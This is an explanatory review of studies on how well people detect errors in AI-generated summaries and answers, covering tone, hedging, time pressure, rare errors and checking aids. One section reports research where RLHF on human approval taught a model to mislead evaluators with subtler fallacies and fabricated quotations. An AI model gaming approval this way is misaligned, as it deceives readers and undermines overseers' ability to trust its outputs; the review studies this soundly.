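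The researchers' own figures are also uncertain. The 300 examples covered five styles, so each style had about 60 at most. The published percentages fit 14 flawed outputs out of 57 for assertive text and 6 out of 48 for cautious text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in the workers' flags, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is less likely to be due to chance because it comes from several hundred outputs. The researchers also knew their hypothesis and could tell assertive text from cautious text by reading it. If they looked harder for errors in the assertive outputs, they would have exaggerated the effect.

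A more basic limitation is that the hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe if it was told to be assertive. When it was told to be cautious, its answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims. Models refused requests 24% of the time when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% with no instruction. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures in the table.

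The result could mean that assertive writing hides errors, or that hesitant writing looks wrong even when it is right. Someone who reads "I don't know much about this" has a reason to flag what follows, whether or not it is true. Both explanations fit the pattern in the table, but only the first would mean that a confident summary makes readers worse at telling sound statements from flawed ones. The second would mean that tone changes their threshold for flagging a statement.

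Comparing the outputs in simple and complex language gives a rough test of whether fluent wording hides errors. If it does, the workers should have missed more errors in simple language. They reported factual errors at 20% of the researchers' rate in simple language and 24% in complex language. They reported inconsistencies at 25% and 24% of the researchers' rate, respectively. The samples are small, but there is no sign of an effect as large as that of tone.

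Another part of the study suggests how tone could affect judgements about facts. In an earlier round, the researchers sometimes showed workers an output that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make an output less true, but the workers marked these outputs as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall impression first, which then influenced their answers to specific questions. An assertive text may benefit from the same process, because assertiveness and overall quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68).

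The workers could have checked the facts, but they had little time. They earned 60p for each pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. A manager with the clinic's record and more time might be less affected by tone.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured whether readers could tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Each of the 301 US participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The rest were trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The models were right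 between 50% and 63% of the time on the questions selected.

The researchers measured discrimination as how often a participant rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

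In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. But the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Length therefore made people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, as the easy-to-read colours did in Reber and Schwarz's experiment.

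Most participants lacked the knowledge to evaluate the explanations. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers.

Length may have a different effect in summaries, because a longer summary can include more of the source. If it mentions the eleven patients who fainted, a manager is right to prefer it. But the result is a reason not to trust a statement just because the model has explained it at length. If the clinic's summary added that 10 mg "reflects standard practice for this class of drug", the dose would seem better supported, even though the dose in the record is 5 mg.

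### Does hedging help readers tell right from wrong?

If a confident tone makes people believe too much, models could hedge, or express doubt. People do respond to hedges. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on an answer 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, small differences between similar phrases mean little, but the 88-point gap is clear.

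Lower reliance is an improvement only if readers reject wrong claims at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a reader rejects every hedged claim and accepts the rest. If the model hedges 35 claims at random, the reader will reject about 35% of both the wrong and the right claims, for a d′ of 0. If the 35 hedged claims instead include 15 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, the reader will reject 75% of the wrong claims and 25% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.3.

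Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges of the first kind. In September 2023, they asked participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth group had no AI. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups with AI, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could search the web, and 404 remained after exclusions.

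The hedged and unhedged answers contained the same information, so this experiment avoids the main problem with the one by Hosking and colleagues. The table counts disagreeing with the AI as a flag. The percentages are Kim and colleagues' statistical estimates, and the d′ values are calculated from them.

| Group and type of answer | Rejected the AI's wrong answers | Rejected the AI's right answers | d′ |
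|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.9 |

In the first-person group, a hedge made people reject more wrong answers and slightly more right ones, and d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, stayed the same. In the impersonal group, d′ was somewhat lower for hedged answers. Both results are roughly what random hedges should produce. The hedges made people more sceptical of an answer without helping them judge it.

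Kim and colleagues emphasise that hedges improved readers' accuracy on wrong answers by more than they reduced it on right ones, but the net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. First-person hedges raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 on right ones. At those rates, random hedging improves overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. In the experiment, half the answers were wrong. For a system that errs 5% of the time, random hedges would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer was much worse than rejecting a right one.

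More encouragingly, people in the first-person group did better than those who never saw a hedge, even on answers without one. Overall, they answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. Seeing hedges on some answers may have prompted them to check the others too. In their comments, 11 participants from the two hedged groups said the system's uncertainty led them to follow its links, and 13 said it led them to search the web.

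The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. But the groups who saw AI answers did not differ significantly from each other in their overall use of sources. The researchers also had not planned in advance to break the results down by right and wrong answers.

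If checking does explain the improvement, hedges helped because participants had somewhere to check. A manager who has only the clinic's summary can't check the dose, so a random hedge would make the manager doubt it more without making it easier to judge.

The first-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although people did not rate it as less trustworthy. The hedges did not eliminate overreliance. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for people who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge.

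### Hedges that match the model's own doubts

Steyvers and colleagues examined informative hedges. In their second experiment, participants saw answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how likely the model was to be right. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the probability the model had given its answer. For example, they kept a rating of an "I am not sure" answer if that probability was low and discarded it if the probability was high.

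In the remaining ratings, participants told right answers from wrong ones better than those in the first experiment, who had read ordinary explanations. The improvement held for all three models. Together with Kim and colleagues' result, this suggests that hedging helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones when it tracks the model's accuracy, and otherwise mostly lowers trust.

The researchers created the match by selecting from ratings they already had, so no participant used a system that hedged this way. Participants had also seen many hedges that did not match, so they had little reason to learn that the phrases meant anything. People who used a well-matched system for weeks might rely on its hedges more and benefit more.

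However, a reader who relies only on hedges can't judge answers more accurately than the probabilities behind them allow. The models' internal probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75% to 78% of the time, so in about a quarter of such pairs the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability. Participants became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers did not improve, because they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. A hedge about the dose would at least show a manager with the clinic's record which line to look up.

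### Why hedging is harder in a summary

In these experiments, a hedge expressed the system's uncertainty about its own answer, but in a summary it can also report uncertainty in the source. If the clinic's summary says that patients "may have preferred" the new tablet, a reader can't tell whether the uncertainty came from the clinic or the model.

The tone of a summary is therefore part of its content. A model that adds "possibly" to a doctor's firm diagnosis misreports the source, as does one that removes a doctor's doubt. This makes the experiment by Kim and colleagues hard to repeat with summaries, because changing the tone can create the kind of error that readers are supposed to find. One solution is to show the model's uncertainty outside the text, for instance in a note beside a dose with the model's estimate of how likely the dose is to match the record.

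Neither method would help with omissions, which leave no sentence to attach a hedge or a note to.

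## What happens when the reader is hurried or errors are rare?

Suppose the clinic's manager has the summary and the 40-page record, but only six minutes before a meeting. If checking a claim against the record takes two minutes, the manager can check three of the summary's nine or so claims. If the manager picks them at random, the chance of checking the dose is about one in three. The real chance is probably lower, because the dose doesn't look doubtful. The manager is even less likely to discover the fainting, because six minutes is only enough time to read about three pages of the record.

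A time limit reduces the number of comparisons a reader can make and makes the reader rely more on surface cues such as a confident tone. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) describe earlier research finding that people under time pressure use less of the available information. They also stay closer to the first answer they see, because moving away from it takes effort and they stop adjusting sooner. When someone reads a summary, the first answer they see is usually the one in the summary.

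### Experiments that varied the time

Swaroop and colleagues tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens, using the alien's symptoms and a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its answer was inferior or wrong.

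In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a 60-second countdown for each alien but could continue after it reached zero. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, overreliance was 41% without the countdown and 59% with it. The countdown also cut their average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41.

Under time pressure, the accuracy score of people using the AI fell only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was usually right and choosing an inferior medicine still earned half marks. Without the AI, scores fell from 66% to 51%. Hurried people were better off with the AI, even though they followed more of its bad advice than people who had more time. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that its staff had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

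The other experiment found a smaller rise in overreliance, from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. Its 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed periods, and those who went from a timed period to an untimed one kept working fast. That weakens the comparison, but it also suggests that working fast can become a habit. A manager who approves summaries quickly during a busy week may keep doing so afterward.

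Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. In work by Cao and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider, presumably because they kept their first answer. That explanation doesn't apply to a manager who starts with the summary and has no earlier answer to keep. Taking more time doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Levy and colleagues' study of clinical annotation, people spent longer on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong but were still less accurate on those items.

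In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot on most of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and confidently give the tempting answer to others. Shaw and Nave call the result "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning.

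One experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the others unlimited time. Another gave some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and showed them after each puzzle whether they were right. The table covers only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and it counts any case where they didn't follow the chatbot's answer as a rejection. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

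| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

The time limit did not make people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers. If anything, it made them reject more of the right ones, though the evidence that it affected responses to right and wrong answers differently was weak (p = 0.10). Some of those apparent rejections may be from people who ran out of time, since the researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. With or without the limit, people who consulted the chatbot could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

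The 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, 32.6% of people with the limit solved a puzzle correctly, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. The limit also made doubting the chatbot less useful. Across Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, time pressure cut the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected and corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%.

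Payment and feedback helped people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and also accepted more right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious. Even so, they followed the chatbot's wrong answers 58% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a manager who approves a summary seldom gets immediate feedback on its accuracy.

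"Surrender" may also be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants would have given them anyway. When participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. A better measure of its influence is the difference in accuracy between people without a chatbot, who solved 45.8% of the puzzles, and people whose chatbot was wrong, who solved 31.5%.

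Participants in these experiments judged one answer at a time instead of checking a summary, and they could in principle work out each answer from what was on the screen. The experiments show that haste can change how people use AI advice, but we can't use them to estimate how many errors a hurried manager would miss in the clinic's summary.

### A model trained on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well on the second model's predictions. If the raters overlook certain errors, the training can reward outputs that contain them.

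Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human judgments makes its errors harder to catch. For their reading task, they used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose an answer, and wrote an argument for it. The researchers trained one version using people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and another using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

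They then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the model's answers to 250 questions before and after training. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes for each item. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and no one saw the same question twice. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

| | Trained on task verdicts | Trained on general preferences |
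|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's true accuracy | Barely any | Barely any |
| Change in how often evaluators approved its answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved a "false positive rate", because they treat approval as the positive verdict. For someone trying to catch errors, it is a miss rate. To make the comparison fair, they calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, evaluators caught more than half of the wrong answers before the model's training and about a third or fewer afterward.

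Even before training, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. After the training on task verdicts, they were wrong more than half the time.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used their full three minutes on both versions. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of a passage and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest.

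Training made the model's arguments harder to fault with that kind of check. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Those mistakes are easy to spot, so training on approval discourages them. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their fallacies subtler, and its invented evidence more convincing. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up.

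In one case, the question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model gave the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more funds, and supported it with apparent quotations containing precise economic figures. Wen and colleagues say the model fabricated this evidence. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The figures were about benefits to national economies, so even if genuine they would not have shown that publishers gained.

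People seem to have missed more errors because the model was rewarded for approval, not because it had additional training as such. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The effect doesn't seem to require hurried raters either, since the people who gave the task verdicts had no time limit. Similarly, in a programming task with ten minutes per item, evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the model was trained and 47.9% after.

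Every evaluator had the same three minutes for each reading item, so training, not haste, explains the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The experiment can't show how many of the wrong answers people would have caught in half an hour. To find out, researchers would have to vary the time evaluators get with the same answers, as Swaroop and colleagues did with their puzzles. Evaluators might catch considerably more wrong answers with more time, because anyone who can search the whole passage can easily expose an invented quotation.

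The effect may also differ in size for summaries. This model was far weaker than current models, and it had to argue for an answer, which gives more scope for persuasion than summarising a record neutrally. But the selection process could work in much the same way. If people rate summaries without checking the source, they will penalise an implausible dose and approve a plausible one, and they will rarely penalise an omission because they won't know about it.

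### Looking for something that is seldom there

Even a reader with plenty of time may miss more errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for an object in a picture, such as a knife in a luggage scan or a tumour in a mammogram. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the results of an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

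Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people need much stronger evidence before reporting one. This threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. d′ did not reliably change, so people could tell pictures with targets from pictures without them about as well as when targets were more common.

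Signal detection theory explains why people might do this. Consider a reader with a d′ of 1.2, like Reader A in the invented example, who sets the threshold to maximize correct verdicts. If 20% of summaries are flawed, this reader should flag about 29% of the flawed ones. If only 2% are flawed, the same reader should flag fewer than 1% of them, because nearly all objections would be false alarms. This policy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, so it makes little sense when the missed error is a wrong dose and the false alarm means spending two minutes checking the record.

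Experience doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no sign that it was weaker in professionals. They also found no sign that time limits changed its size, but tasks with strict deadlines tend to be simpler in other ways, which could hide a difference.

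The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for prohibited items in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Still, a manager who often corrects clumsy wording in summaries might not watch for a wrong dose if the model almost never makes that error.

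The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting larger shifts. The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. People probably come to expect nothing when they are frequently told there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare.

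People who read summaries seldom get systematic feedback, which might protect them, but the feedback they do get may be lopsided. A manager who questions a sound summary soon learns that the objection was mistaken, but may never find out about a wrong dose they approved. Over time, this could make the manager less willing to object.

A higher threshold may not fully explain the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets present 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. Someone reading a long series of accurate summaries could easily drift in the same way.

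### When the reader stops checking

The low-prevalence effect concerns people who are still searching for errors. Someone who supervises a usually reliable machine may stop monitoring it properly, which psychologists call automation complacency. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A manager with other urgent work has a reason not to check the record, and a run of accurate summaries makes skipping the check seem safe.

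The review covers automated and decision support systems that long predate language models, but similar behaviour occurs with text. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, a participant stopped checking quotations after one proved genuine. One case can't show how common this is. Stopping may also have been reasonable, since finding one genuine quotation is some evidence that the next will be genuine too.

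Complacency and a high threshold for objecting need different remedies. A reminder that missed errors have serious consequences might help a manager who has compared the dose with the record but hesitates to object. Managers who never opened the record have no discrepancy to report, so lowering their threshold would only make them object to whatever sounds odd. The same distinction applies to the physicians who sent flawed drafts unedited.

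### Do better summaries make the remaining errors harder to catch?

Both lines of research suggest that readers will catch a smaller share of errors as summaries become more accurate. The evidence is indirect, because the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but no prose. Reading a summary also differs from scanning a picture, because readers have a reason to take in every sentence even when they aren't looking for errors.

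Experiments with text have often shown readers far more errors than a good summariser would make. In the experiments by Nahar, Ben Abacha, Biro and their colleagues, between about a fifth and two thirds of the texts were flawed. None of them varied that share to see how it affected detection. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same few flawed summaries, but mix in many sound ones for one group and only a few for the other. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, the published detection rates overstate how often readers would catch an accurate summariser's errors.

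Even if readers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, better summaries would usually leave fewer errors uncaught. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiment, the miss rate more than quadrupled when targets became rare, but the number of missed targets fell from about 3.5 per 100 pictures to 0.3. Uncaught errors in summaries would increase only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank, and the miss rate can't exceed 100%. The physicians tested by Biro and colleagues missed about two thirds of the planted errors. If a better model made half as many errors, fewer would reach patients even if the physicians stopped checking.

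This calculation assumes that people use the summaries as before and that the remaining errors are no more serious. Suppose 20 of every 100 summaries from the clinic's current model are flawed and the manager catches half of them, so 10 get through. With a better model, 2 in 100 are flawed and the manager catches one in ten, so 1.8 get through. But if the clinic trusts the new model enough to use six times as many summaries, it acts on almost 11 flawed ones. The harm could also grow if the old errors were mostly wrong dates and the new ones are omissions like that of the eleven patients who fainted.

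The manager would also contribute less. The manager caught 10 flawed summaries in every 100 from the old model, but would have to read 500 from the new one to catch one. That would leave very few chances to learn what the remaining errors look like.

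## Which aids help readers find more errors?

A tool that let the clinic's manager check nine claims in six minutes instead of three claims would be useful even if the manager judged each claim no better than before. But a tool can also save time because it leads the manager to accept claims without checking them. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many errors readers catch with the tool, how often they object to sound statements, and how long they take.

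Few experiments provide all three. Model-written critiques helped people catch more errors in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, though the critiques' false-alarm rate is unknown. Warnings also helped in the experiments by Nahar and colleagues. Other aids retrieve evidence, explain why a statement is right, or mark the text.

### Retrieved passages and a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check details that a language model had extracted from a document. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, extracted five details, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three news articles about research on threatened animals. Its answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw. For example, one article reported that leaving carrion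 out for predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer included the same feeding method but gave the result as a 35% rise in breeding success.

The researchers recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and divided them into three groups of 54. One group could read and search the full article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The third saw only an explanation by the same model that wrote the answer. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed wrong answers anyway.

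| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| d′ | about 2.0 | about 1.9 | about 1.8 |
| Time per answer (correct verdicts only) | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

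The detection rates, false-alarm rates and d′ values are estimates calculated from the first two rows, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

Neither the passages nor the explanations raised accuracy. The passages cut the time per answer by 28%, and people who used them caught slightly more errors but also rejected more right answers. The explanations cut the time by 45%, but people who read them missed most of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues found that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

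The d′ values are similar, which suggests that the explanations mainly made people less willing to object. But the model may have refused to defend some of the wrong answers this group caught, in which case the participants only had to agree with the model.

Overall accuracy would be misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose only 5 of 100 answers were wrong, and readers caught wrong answers and rejected correct ones at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of the explanations would give about 95 correct verdicts, compared with about 90 for readers of the full article. But they would miss about three of the five errors, while readers of the full article would miss about one.

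The explanations also raised people's trust in the answers to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the full article and 4.3 among those given the passages. Yet people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, so an explanation may influence people even if they consider it only moderately reliable.

The experiment tested machine verdicts under unfavorable conditions, because the model was set up to defend each answer. A model that compared the answer with the source neutrally might help people catch more errors. Irons and colleagues mention earlier work in which presenting arguments both for and against a claim showed promise but did not eliminate overreliance.

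Accuracy with each aid also depended on the type of detail. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, such as the main finding, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. They also seemed more accurate with the full article than with the passages, but that difference was not statistically significant. Three paragraphs may not be enough to check a sentence that draws on several parts of a document, as sentences in summaries often do.

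For the clinic's summary, a search based on "starting dose of 10 mg" would probably find the line that gives 5 mg, because most of the words match. A search based on the preference the summary claims patients have would return other lines about patients, but it could not rule out that something else in the record supports the claim. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting material, so these detection rates apply to readers who use the aid.

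### Web search results

Evidence from outside a text can help too. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search*, using general-knowledge questions as some of them had in their experiment on warnings. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers in August 2024. Each of the 560 American participants rated the accuracy of three true answers, three with subtle falsehoods and three with conspicuous ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

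One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of Google's top three results for each question. A third group had a search bar with the question already typed in. People in this group could reword the question but had to run the search and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Subtle falsehoods | Conspicuous falsehoods |
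|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of true ones, so they helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more suspicious. The gap between true answers and subtle falsehoods grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with the participant's own search. Subtle falsehoods still scored above the middle of the scale, even with search results. These are average ratings, so they don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

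People who ran their own searches rated true answers higher than the other groups did, and were generally more confident in their judgements. But they were no better at recognising false answers than people who saw the fixed results. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that searching took more time and effort.

About 91% of the search results in both groups contained a correct answer, so the study tested the effect of good evidence. Lower-quality results might do harm. Nahar and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

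Search results lowered people's overall rating of the model from 3.55 to 3.34 when the results were fixed and to 3.33 when people ran their own searches. A developer who chose features by user satisfaction might therefore remove one that helps people recognise falsehoods.

A web search is less useful for checking a summary of a private record. The clinic's manager might learn from a search that treatment with the tablet normally starts at 5 mg, which would be a good reason to question the 10 mg dose. But the search could not show what dose the clinic used. If the clinic had chosen an unusual dose, the search would make the manager doubt an accurate summary.

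### Links between a summary and its source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested an aid made for summaries. The summary and source appear side by side, and when the reader points at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the source lights up. GPT-4 writes the summary, splits it into small claims and matches each claim to a passage.

Links to the source can expose false claims. If nothing in the source matches a claim, the phrase may have no link, a sign that it may be unsupported. If a related passage contradicts the claim, the link takes the reader to that passage. In one example, a summary said a doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the link led to a line describing her hypertension as stable. In the clinic's summary, "10 mg" would link to the 5 mg in the record, and the remark about patients' preferences should have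 no link.

The researchers tested the links on 20 people, most of them recruited from a patient and family advisory council. Each person answered four questions about medical notes whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4, and four about notes whose summaries doctors had checked. They had the links for two of the four questions in each set.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
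| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Time per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Correct answers, checked summaries | 75% | 90% |

When the summary contained errors, people answered questions faster and far more accurately with the links. The questions required them to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the source, so a correct answer is a reasonable sign that they caught the error. They were about equally confident with and without the links, even though they were nearly always wrong without them.

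The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody tells the clinic's manager to look at the dose. Each question in the study directed people to the part of the note where the summary was wrong. The sample was also small, with 12.5% and 70% corresponding to 5 and 28 correct answers out of 40, and the statistical test treated answers from the same person as independent.

The experiment does not give a false-alarm rate. Accuracy on the checked summaries did not fall, which is reassuring, but the researchers had told participants that experts had validated those summaries.

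The links can be wrong. Doctors reviewed 159 links and judged 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. An incorrect link could make a false claim look supported. When the researchers had doctors correct the summaries and links in a trial, each summary and its source took 10 to 25 minutes, although a typical summary had 150 words and a typical source 300. At that rate, correcting the links would take far longer than reading both texts.

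### Highlights that made wrong answers more convincing

In a different experiment, visible links between two texts led people to miss more errors. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models colour the key facts in a question and the places where those facts reappeared in the answer. They then gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each answer to a set of arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems. The answers, half of them wrong, came from versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

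| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Right answers rejected | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| d′ (calculated from these rates) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

The students worked faster with highlights, but they accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, and became somewhat worse at telling them apart. Nguyen and colleagues point out that highlights could still improve overall accuracy when a model is usually right. Based on the figures in the table, this would happen if fewer than about 25% of the model's answers were wrong. Accuracy would improve because readers would reject fewer correct answers, but they would still miss more of the errors.

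The type of error may explain why the links in *Traceable Text* helped and these highlights didn't. If a summary says "10 mg", a link to the 5 mg dose in the source shows the reader what is wrong. The coloured facts in an arithmetic problem show only that the answer used the numbers in the question, and it may still multiply them where it should divide. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and time limits, so this explanation is uncertain.

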